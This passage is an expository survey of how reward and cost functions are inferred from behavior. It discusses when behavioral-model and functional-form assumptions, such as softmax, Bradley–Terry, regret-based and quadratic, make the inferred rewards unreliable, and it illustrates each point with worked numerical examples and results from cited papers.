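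For problems with more options, Norets and Kenichi Shimizu propose a flexible alternative in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They model the errors as a mixture of Gumbel distributions with different centers and spreads, much as in the example of the attentive and distracted rater. This keeps the exact formulas that make Gumbel errors convenient. They prove that when the number of states is finite, for any error distribution with a finite mean and a density that is positive everywhere, some mixture produces the same choice probabilities. An exact match in the bus-engine model can take 182 components, but a few give a good approximation. When they applied the method to Norets and Tang's exact probabilities, it recovered the same set of costs.

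They then simulated Gilleskie's model of doctor visits and work absence during an illness. The simulated data covered 100 people over 8 periods, with errors drawn from a mixture of two Gumbel distributions. In the counterfactual, doctor visits are free. The table shows the expected number of visits.

| | Visits at current prices | Visits if they are free |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.49 | 2.31 |
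| Estimate assuming Gumbel errors | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| 95% confidence interval assuming Gumbel errors | 1.15–1.55 | 1.46–1.94 |
| Estimate with flexible errors | 1.37 | 1.72 |
| 95% posterior interval with flexible errors | 1.17–1.58 | 1.28–2.18 |
| 95% interval for the identified set | 0.99–1.84 | 1.10–3.99 |

With Gumbel errors, the model's interval contains the true value at current prices, but its interval for free visits, 1.46–1.94, misses the true value of 2.31. An analyst who checked only the prediction at current prices would not see this error. The interval for the identified set contains the true value for free visits, but is six times as wide as the Gumbel interval. At current prices it is only about twice as wide, because the data bear directly on what people do at those prices.

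The flexible model estimates the counterfactual no better, since 1.72 is almost the same as 1.70. Its advantage is showing how uncertain the estimate is, but its ordinary posterior interval still stops at 2.18, just below the true value. The prior can make such an interval too narrow, as it can for the approval rate when raters skip answers.

The interval of 1.10–3.99 combines ordinary sampling error with the ambiguity that would remain with unlimited data, and the table does not separate the two. With only 100 people, sampling error could account for a substantial part of the interval's width. Norets and Shimizu chose errors that were not Gumbel, so the simulation shows that the standard model can fail badly, but not how often it does. The flexible model here gave the most weight to a mixture of two components and little to a single Gumbel distribution, so an analyst who fitted it would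 have had reason to doubt the standard model.

### Cases where the logistic form is harmless or exact

Some uses of a reward need only a ranking. Under any increasing, symmetric link, a preference rate above 50% means the preferred answer has the higher reward. In the example with answers A, B and C, every link in the table therefore ranks A above B and B above C. A developer who generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score does not need to know the size of the gaps. The link matters when someone averages the scores, as in the choice between the cautious and risky models.

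The Bradley–Terry model is also testable. With three answers, it fits three preference rates using two free score gaps, which leaves one prediction to check. With ten answers, it fits 45 rates using nine gaps, which leaves 36. If the model passes these checks, it summarizes the comparisons well. A failure doesn't necessarily show that the assumed link between score gaps and preference rates is wrong, because disagreement among raters can produce the same pattern.

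In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a question, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a rejected answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry form is exact for these comparisons if the developer draws the rejected answer independently of the chosen one.

To see why, write P⁺(y) for the probability that y is the chosen answer in a pair and P⁻(y) for the probability that it is the rejected one. Among pairs that contain answers y and z, the odds that y is the chosen one are

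P⁺(y)P⁻(z) / (P⁺(z)P⁻(y))

This is exactly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts if each answer's score is ln(P⁺(y)/P⁻(y)). Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores rank the answers in the same order as the judge.

The logistic curve in this result comes from the developer's sampling procedure. In the theory, the judge never makes a mistake, so the data contain no error rates from which to infer how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another. The size of the score gaps instead depends on N, how the developer picks the rejected answer, and which answers the language model tends to generate.

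Suppose the judge ranks answer A above 90% of the model's answers, B above 50% and C above 10%, and that each answer is rare. If the rejected answer is drawn at random, the score is (N − 1) times the logarithm of the answer's percentile rank, plus a constant. The developer could instead use the worst answer from a separate batch of N as the rejected answer.

| Rejected answer | N | A–B gap | B–C gap | p must exceed |
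|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random draw | 2 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.73 |
| Independent random draw | 4 | 1.76 | 4.83 | 0.73 |
| Worst of a separate batch | 2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| Worst of a separate batch | 4 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 0.50 |

The last column again gives the probability of A above which the risky model has the higher average score. In every row, the judge's opinions are the same and the Bradley–Terry form is exact, yet the threshold is 0.73 with one way of picking the rejected answer and 0.50 with the other. Neither number contains information about how the judge would feel about the gamble.

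The mix of answers has a similar effect. If the language model generates more answers between A and B in quality, so that B drops to the 30th percentile while A stays at the 90th, the A–B gap with N = 2 and random rejected answers rises from 0.59 to 1.10. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately generate more answers between the ones they most need the reward model to tell apart.

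Developers usually take the rejected answer from the same batch as the chosen one, either at random or by picking the worst. The two answers are then not independent, and the Bradley–Terry form generally fails. Because the better answer always wins, a reward model can keep improving its fit by widening every score gap, unless the size of its scores is limited. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such limits and some technical conditions, the score gaps approach those from independent sampling as the batch size N grows. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected answer is random and exponentially when it is the worst, so the bound is loosest at N = 2, the ordinary pairwise comparison.

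## Varying the assumed model of human behavior

Suppose a shopper likes two brands of coffee equally but picks brand A 60% of the time because it is at eye level. An analyst who assumes softmax behavior infers that A is worth 0.41 more than B. To correct this error, the analyst has to question the behavioral model. Watching the shopper for longer won't help, because the bias pushes every choice in the same direction. Changing the shape of the random errors won't help either, because every increasing, symmetric link function turns a rate above 50% into a preference for A.

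### Why behavior alone doesn't reveal a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst could learn without assuming any behavioral model. They call the rule that turns a reward into behavior a "planner". A planner p and a reward R are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, given the right planner. The proof is that one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

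If the shopper always buys brand A, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the shopper does, 0 for anything else |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the shopper does, 0 for anything else |
| Do what the shopper does, regardless of reward | 0 for everything |
| Take the brand at eye level | Any reward, including one that favors B |

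Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. An analyst can construct them for any policy, so watching the shopper in other stores won't rule them out. But when the behavioral model is known, observing people in enough different environments can remove most of the ambiguity.

An assistant that doesn't know which reward to maximize faces a large practical risk. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss any policy could cause.

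Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits. A program can produce that policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward. If that step takes 100 bits, every compatible pair has at least 999,900 bits. If another 100 bits are enough to turn the policy into a degenerate pair, that pair has at most 1,000,100 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

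The explanation that most people would find reasonable is probably much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this qualitatively and don't prove it. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may judge differently when asked the questions in a different order.

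Simplicity also doesn't show whether a person wants something or its opposite. For any compatible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) is also compatible, where −p responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. For example, a rational person who wants A to win behaves exactly like an anti-rational person who wants A to lose. The second description differs from the first by only two changes of sign, which take a few bits. Which pair is shorter depends on details of the programming language, which are not evidence about the person. Those details could still affect the conclusion, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. A difference of 10 bits would favor the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1.

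### Replies to the theorem

One reply is to use a different measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting computing time as well as program length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, although for two of the three they have to let the planner read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the pair whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the other two. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement. The requirement also doesn't exclude the pair with both signs reversed.

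Another reply is that biases may be sensible ways of saving mental effort, at least in the environment where humans evolved. This would restrict the possible planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

A more promising possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. She would call in either case, but her calculations would be different. An analyst who could read those calculations might be able to tell which outcome she wants, if they knew which parts of her brain represented the cards, Bob and winning.

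People do manage to infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would let an analyst learn the rest from data.

In partial identification, the identified set contains every reward until the analyst adds a behavioral assumption. A fairly weak assumption can shrink the set a lot. For example, assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the anti-rational planner and the planner that ignores rewards. But even this assumption fails if the shopper slightly prefers B and still buys A more often because of its place on the shelf. Analysts therefore also need to know how much harm a slightly wrong behavioral model can do.

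### Measuring the damage from a wrong model

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines mathematically when a wrong behavioral model still gives nearly the right reward. The analyst assumes that people follow a model f, but they actually follow g. If the true reward is R*, the analyst sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward R̂ that satisfies f(R̂) = g(R*). The assumed model f is ε-robust to g if R̂ is always within a distance ε of R*. The definition also requires that f recover the reward to within ε when people do follow f, and that f be able to explain every policy that g can produce.

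The definition needs a distance between rewards, and Skalse and Abate use one called STARC. For each reward, they take the version with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ only by potential shaping or redistribution over next states, and scale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Simply subtracting one reward from the other wouldn't work, because doubling a reward changes its values but not the preferences it implies, and two tiny rewards can be close together yet imply opposite preferences.

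For example, suppose a driver chooses among three routes that all lead back to the same place. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

| Inferred rewards for the three routes | Distance from 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

Skalse and Abate treat a distance of 0.5 as a very large error and describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their formula, though, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still serious, since in this example it is enough to rank the wrong route first.

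They prove the following results for the softmax model, and for the version with an entropy bonus:

| What the analyst gets wrong | Can the model guarantee a distance below 0.5? |
|---|---|
| The noise scale σ, or the weight on entropy | Yes, the distance is 0 |
| The discount factor, by any amount | No |
| The transition probabilities, by any amount | No |
| The policy, by a small amount in any direction | No |

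The assumption that people always act optimally does worse. Except in the simplest problems, it can't guarantee a small distance even when it is correct, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

The discount-factor result relies on potential shaping, which adds deposits and refunds to the reward. Suppose a taxi driver receives 950 on reaching the airport and pays 1,000 on leaving an hour later. These payments cancel at an hourly discount factor of 0.95, but at 0.949 they make the visit worth 1 more. Payments ten times as large would make it worth 10 more, and large enough payments can change the ranking of policies completely even when the error in the discount factor is tiny.

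For transition probabilities, the cause is redistribution over next states. A reward that fits the observed behavior can have any average value under different transition probabilities, as with the taxi driver's failed switches, so it may penalize an action that the true reward favors.

Small errors in the policy change the inferred reward most when a person is nearly indifferent. A softmax shopper picks A over B 50.25% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 1, yet an analyst would need about 150,000 choices to tell them apart, and a shelf-position effect of 0.02 on the log odds in favor of the less valuable item would reverse the inferred preference. The shopper loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly when the gap is 0.01, but the STARC distance doesn't reflect this because it scales every reward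 to the same length.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including implausible ones. If the airport payments can't exceed 10, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor changes the value of an hour's visit by only 0.01. Lau's bus-engine model has two cost parameters, and its fitted costs also moved only slightly after a small change in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. Part of the protection against such errors then comes from the parameterization, so an audit has to test the parameterization too.

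### Conditions that keep the error in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about rewards with a few unknown parameters θ. They measure error in the behavioral model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

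For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, Hong and colleagues construct a worst-case demonstrator who is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrator differs from the model only in narrow spikes of probability around the exact actions in the dataset. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice because a real person who often steers at 10 degrees will also sometimes steer at 10.1.

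They rule out such spikes by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of θ, meaning that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. They then prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average is over the states that people actually visit.

In the coffee example, let θ be how much the shopper prefers A, and suppose the analyst knows it lies between −1 and 1. The true value is 0, but the shelf makes the shopper pick A 60% of the time instead of 50%. The divergence is 0.020 and c is about 0.16, so the squared error is at most about 0.25. The actual squared error is 0.41², or about 0.16. If the shelf had half the effect on the log odds, the divergence and the squared error would both fall to about a quarter of these values. More accurate behavioral models therefore lead to more accurate rewards, even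 though the shopper's bias is systematic.

The concavity condition can fail in ordinary problems. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ increases, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one θ fits the data. This assumption excludes the deposits and redistributed rewards behind Skalse and Abate's results, which largely explains why the two papers sound so different. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether the concavity condition normally holds.

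Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula gives an upper bound of 667 on the divergence, even though a model that chose among the five actions uniformly at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

Their simulations are more informative. In three grid worlds, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to future rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play. In each case, the squared error in the inferred parameter grew no faster than linearly with the divergence.

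Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human behavior. Their assumed model mixed this policy with near-optimal play. As they increased this policy's share of the mixture, the estimated position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate, with no sudden large errors.

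This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The reward had one unknown parameter, and the researchers improved the assumed model by mixing in the correct one. A real analyst has to improve the model without knowing the correct one, and might fix one bias while overlooking another.

### Options the person never considered

A behavioral model also assumes which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper one.

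Suppose an analyst initially considers two rewards equally likely. Under one, the flashy pack is worth 2 more than the cheap pack, and under the other it is worth 2 less. If the shopper saw both packs, the softmax model gives buying the flashy one a probability of 88% under the first reward and 12% under the second, so after seeing that purchase the analyst becomes 88% sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging. If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the purchase was certain under either reward, and the analyst should stay at 50%. The shift from 50% to 88% therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the shopper saw both packs.

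Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on grids where a robot learns from a person's route how bad it is to cross lava or take a long time. They varied the routes available to the person and those included in the robot's model of the person's choices. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct set. There were 24 cases of each kind, and "best route" means the best one in either set.

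| Could the person choose the best route? | Assumed set compared with the real one | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some routes missing, others added | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the averages depend on a minority of cases. In the worst case, the robot lost 24.7. This can happen when the person picks the better of two bad routes, but the robot assumes the choice was between that route and several better ones. The person then appears to have chosen the worst route available, and the robot learns to seek out lava.

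Freedman and colleagues prove that when the person would pick the same route from either set, the average loss is zero if each mistake is as likely as its reverse, which explains the matching figures of 0.04 and −0.04. They suggest that designers who are unsure should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the most harmful kind of mistake less likely. However, they mostly drew the sets at random. When they gave the simulated person one realistic bias, considering only routes that end at the goal, the robot lost 0.67 even though its only error was assuming too large a set.

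### Judging clips by reward or by regret

Developers who train robots or game-playing agents often show raters two short clips of behavior and ask which is better. The standard behavioral model assumes that raters compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. An alternative model assumes they compare regret, which is how far the behavior in each clip falls short of the best possible behavior.

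Suppose a delivery van starts 8 moves from its destination. It receives a reward of −1 for each move, +50 for reaching the destination, and +1 for each coin the first time it collects that coin. In one of two clips, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves toward the destination and collects none.

| | Toward the coins | Toward the destination |
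|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Most the van can still earn afterwards | 39 | 45 |
| Total | 38 | 42 |
| Regret (42 minus the total) | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of being preferred, if raters use partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Probability of being preferred, if raters use regret | 2% | 98% |

If raters use regret, 98% of them will choose the van that heads for its destination. An analyst who assumes partial return can attribute this preference only to the coins, because both clips contain three moves. The analyst would conclude that each coin has a reward of −2, when its true reward is 1.

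W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret fits human preferences better than partial return and leads to more accurate rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a similar delivery game, then asked them to compare clips. Predicting that people would prefer the clip with less regret was correct more often than predicting they would prefer the one with the higher partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points, in all four control groups for which both accuracies are available.

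The study mainly aimed to get people to answer in a way that fits the model. In the first experiment, the researchers showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of these two measures and use it. In the third, they gave the same training but collected answers about a different game with different rewards. In the fourth, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

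| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Answers predicted, control | Answers predicted, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
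| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases in the table are statistically significant. In most comparisons, rewards learned from the changed answers also led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. The main exception was training people to use partial return in the original game, which made the learned rewards worse.

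Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a good decision can have a bad result. Neither question shifted answers significantly toward its intended model. One, meant to make people consider where the van ends up, shifted answers toward the regret model instead.

The samples outside the first experiment are small. The significance tests compare individual answers, although each person gave up to 50, so the results are less certain than they appear. The researchers excluded 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the main question experiment for failing a comprehension test or preferring a clip with the worst possible ending. The remaining people may be unusually attentive.

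The changed answers also may not express the raters' own judgment. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained to use partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check that the changed answers still reflected the right reward because they had taught raters that reward themselves. A developer who doesn't know the reward can't make that check, so an audit should record the question and training that raters received as part of the behavioral model.

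For language models, the choice between the two models of human behavior usually matters less, because raters typically compare complete single answers with nothing following them. The choice will matter more if developers collect comparisons of parts of long conversations or tasks.

### Learning the behavioral model

An analyst can also try to estimate people's biases from tasks in which the reward is already known. For example, the coffee shopper could choose between two identical packets, one of them at eye level. The packets have equal reward, so if the shopper takes the eye-level one 60% of the time, the shelf adds 0.41 to the log odds. Suppose the shopper also picks brand A, at eye level, over a third brand 75% of the time. The reward difference would be 1.10 under the softmax model alone, but subtracting the shelf's effect leaves 0.69.

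Learning a whole planner this way is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt that starts from the softmax rule and adapts a flexible planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. It assumes that the true planner is close to softmax and that there are examples to learn it from. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

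Using tasks with known rewards still requires assumptions. People in an experiment may not care about the reward they were given, or may also want to finish quickly. Even if they care only about that reward, the analyst must assume that their biases are the same in tasks where the reward is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, because a planner that is rational in every test and anti-rational everywhere else would look the same in the tests as one that is always rational.

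What the tests can provide is a realistic starting point for sensitivity analysis. The shopper may pay more attention to shelf position in a busy store than in an experiment, so the analyst can vary the size of the bias:

| Share who would take the eye-level packet if both were identical | Effect on the log odds | Amount by which A is better than the third brand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 |
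| 60% (measured) | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0 |

The claim that the shopper prefers A has a breakdown point of 1.10, about 2.7 times the measured effect. The estimated size of the preference is much less robust, because it falls by nearly two-thirds if the true share is 70% instead of 60%.

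## Testing the functional form of a reward or cost

An analyst who has the right behavioral model still has to choose a parameterization. As in Leamer's fertilizer example, forms that fit equally well inside the observed range can give very different predictions outside it.

### What each assumption adds outside the observed range

Suppose a workshop owner chooses output x to minimize c(x) − px, the production cost minus the revenue at price p. A permit caps output at 1 unit, and c(0) = 0. An analyst sees prices from 0 to 2 and finds that output is always p/2.

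These choices determine the cost of every output up to 1. A small rise in price increases profit by the rise times the output, x = p/2, so profit at price p is p²/4. Cost is revenue minus profit, or p²/2 − p²/4 = p²/4, which is x². A new permit will allow 3 units, and the analyst wants to know what they would cost.

| Assumption about output above 1 unit | Cost of 3 units |
|---|---|
| None | Any value |
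| Cost never decreases | At least 1 |
| Cost is convex (marginal cost never falls) | At least 5 |
| Marginal cost keeps rising, at between half and twice the observed rate | 7–13 |
| Cost is quadratic | Exactly 9 |

The lower bound of 5 relies on the owner's choices, which show that marginal cost has reached 2 by the first unit, and on the assumption of convexity, which keeps it at 2 or more for the next two units. Going from "at least 5" to "exactly 9" uses no further evidence. The claim that 3 units cost at least 8 holds as long as marginal cost keeps rising at 75% or more of the observed rate.

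The bounds also depend on what else the owner could have done. Without the permit, the owner could have made 3 units at a price of 2, for 4 more in revenue than making 1. The owner still chose to make 1, so the other two would have cost at least 4, and 3 units cost at least 5 whatever the shape of the cost function. *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) proves the general result that the more options a person had, the fewer cost functions can explain the choice.

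A good fit inside the observed range is weak evidence that 3 units would cost 9. The cost function x² + 0.001x¹⁰ is also convex, and under it the owner would make 0.995 units instead of 1 at the highest price. Few datasets could reveal such a small difference, but 3 units would then cost 68 instead of 9.

### Quadratic costs

Inverse optimal control means inferring a cost from movements or control actions. Kalman studied the standard version, which has linear responses and quadratic costs.

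Suppose a driver is x meters from the center of the lane, drifting sideways at speed v, and chooses a sideways acceleration u. If the driver minimizes the total of x² + 2v² + u² over time, the best rule is u = −x − 2v. The cost x² + 2xv + 2v² + u² leads to the same rule. The extra term, 2xv, is an example of potential shaping in continuous time. Since v is the rate at which x changes, 2xv is the rate at which x² changes. Over any maneuver that ends in the center, the term therefore adds up to minus the square of the starting offset, whatever the driver does on the way.

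The two costs suggest different motives. At 1 meter off center and a speed of 1, the first cost is 3 (leaving out the acceleration) whether the car is drifting outwards or returning. The second is 5 when the car is drifting outwards and 1 when it is returning.

Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, show that with n state variables, m controls and a fixed cost of control effort, (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 numbers in the quadratic cost remain undetermined even if the analyst knows the control rule perfectly. The driver has two state variables and one control, which leaves one free number, the coefficient on xv. With ten state variables and three controls, 28 of the 55 numbers are free. Requiring the cost never to be negative limits their range (the coefficient on xv must lie between −2.83 and 2.83) but usually leaves infinitely many possibilities.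 Li and colleagues suggest choosing the cost matrix that is best for numerical stability, a computational criterion unrelated to the driver.

Analysts can get a unique answer by fixing more of the cost in advance. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that only one quadratic state cost fits a known control rule if the task lasts at least n + 2 time steps, the cost of effort is fixed and the final state has no separate cost. The proof also requires some technical conditions on the system. The condition on the final state matters because, as Li and colleagues show, each state cost that fits goes with exactly one final cost. In the driver's case, an analyst can replace the xv term with a cost on the final offset, so setting the final cost to zero selects one answer, as a normalization would.

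Behavior can still contradict the quadratic form. If the driver's rule were u = −x − v, the only quadratic cost without an xv term that fits would be x² − v² + u², which rewards drifting sideways. Adding an xv term still leaves the −v² term, so no quadratic cost that is never negative can explain this driver. A quadratic cost also can't explain a driver who responds less than proportionally to large offsets. But a driver who passes both checks might still have some other cost. For example, the driver who halves every offset could have either a quadratic or a fourth-power cost.

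### Weighted sums of chosen features

A more flexible approach is to write the cost as a weighted sum of chosen features (basis functions), such as energy use, jerkiness and time. No small change to the best action lowers the total cost. That condition is linear in the weights, so the analyst can solve for them directly.

Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, give a test for whether the weights are unique. They build a matrix from the observed movement and the features, and the weights are unique up to scale if the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. The proof assumes that the feature set includes every feature that matters. If one is missing, a longer observation will tend to raise the rank by one, and then no weights fit exactly. Measurement noise can have the same effect. If the feature set includes many extra features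 to be safe, several combinations of weights may fit, and then no amount of observation will make the weights unique.

Their simulations also show how an assumption in the fitting method can change the inferred motive. The true weights on two squared state variables and on effort were 0.51, 0.85 and 0.17. Given only part of a movement, older methods that ignored what came after that part could return 0.02, −0.38 and 0.92. The negative weight implies that large values of the second state variable lower the cost, when they actually raise it.

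Finding a unique parameter value that fits the data is not evidence that the cost has the assumed functional form, even if the calculations are correct. Pauwels and colleagues consider a vehicle that travels to a destination at a speed u of at most 1, with a cost of 1 + (α/2)u² per minute. If the vehicle travels at a constant speed of 0.5, only α = 8 fits. If it travels at the speed limit, any α from 0 to 2 fits. If its speed varies, no α fits.

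The fourth-power family 1 + βu⁴ also has exactly one member that fits a speed of 0.5, with β = 5.33. If time becomes twice as valuable, the 1 in each formula becomes 2. The quadratic cost then predicts a speed of 0.71, and the fourth-power cost predicts 0.59. Each family gives a single prediction, but the observed speed doesn't favor either one.

### A basis that always gives an answer

*An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials* (Nakano, 2026) shows how much a convenient basis can simplify the problem. The method infers a landscape U from the positions of something that drifts uphill while random noise pushes it around, such as an animal attracted to certain places. Nakano fixes the cost of movement at half the squared speed. This makes U the negative of the lowest remaining cost, so estimating U is a form of inverse optimal control.

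The analyst writes U as −Σ αₖψₖ, where the ψₖ are chosen basis functions. In one dimension, if the pattern of positions is stable over time, the weights solve

Σₖ αₖ × average(ψⱼ′ψₖ′) = (σ²/2) × average(ψⱼ″), for each j

where σ measures the noise and the averages run over the observed positions. This is one system of linear equations. It has exactly one solution unless some combination of the basis functions is flat everywhere the animal went.

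Suppose an animal spends its time near two waterholes, at −1 and +1, so that the average of x² is 1, and σ² is 0.16. An analyst who uses the single basis function x² gets 4α = 0.16, so α = 0.04 and U = −0.04x². This landscape peaks at 0, halfway between the waterholes, where the animal hardly ever goes. The estimate is unique and the calculation is correct, but the family contains no landscape with two peaks.

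Nakano proves that the equations, with unlimited data, return the member of the family whose slopes are closest on average to the true ones. In a simulation with a known two-peaked landscape and 1,000 trajectories, it is therefore possible to separate the error due to the basis from the rest:

| Basis functions | Error in the estimated slopes | Smallest error possible with that basis |
|---|---|---|
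| 5 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 13 | 0.0052 | 0.0001 |
| 21 | 0.0075 | Below 0.0001 |
| 81 | 0.0077 | Below 0.0001 |

With five or nine functions, the functional form causes almost all of the error, and more trajectories would hardly help. With 13 or more, the error comes almost entirely from limited data and from a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable. Nobody can make this table for a real animal, because the last column requires knowing the true landscape.

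Nakano also applied the method to 1,725 GPS positions of an African buffalo named Pepper. A conventional method with the same 169 basis functions produced a very different landscape (the two had a correlation of −0.27). A separate check found that circulation made up about 46% of the squared fitted drift for Pepper and 54% for a second buffalo, Cilla. No landscape can represent circulation. Nakano's simulations show that it need not distort the estimated landscape, but predictions of a buffalo's next move from the landscape alone would leave out the circulation.

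### The distance between behavior and a family

An analyst can test a family of cost functions without knowing the true cost. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) measure the distance from the observed behavior to the nearest behavior that is optimal under some choice of weights on the basis functions.

Suppose a robot chooses where to put a cup on a table. Its cost is a weighted sum of the squared distance to a person at (0, 0) and the squared distance to a shelf at (40, 0), in centimeters. Whatever the weights, the lowest-cost position is on the line between the person and the shelf. With equal weights, the robot puts the cup at (20, 0). The person moves it to (10, 20), away from a laptop that the robot's features don't include.

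The nearest position the family can explain is (10, 0), so the distance is 20 cm. A robot that ignored this distance and used the best-fitting weights would raise the weight on being close to the person from 0.5 to 0.75. It would then put the next cup closer to the person, even though the person was concerned only about the laptop.

In larger problems, the exact distance is hard to find because each set of weights has its own optimal behavior. Bečanović and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For any set of weights, the distance from the observation to the behavior those weights make optimal is an upper bound, and they lower it by searching over weights. For the lower bound, they loosen the equations that connect weights and behavior until the problem becomes convex. The looser problem allows every valid solution and some invalid ones, so its minimum can't exceed the true distance.

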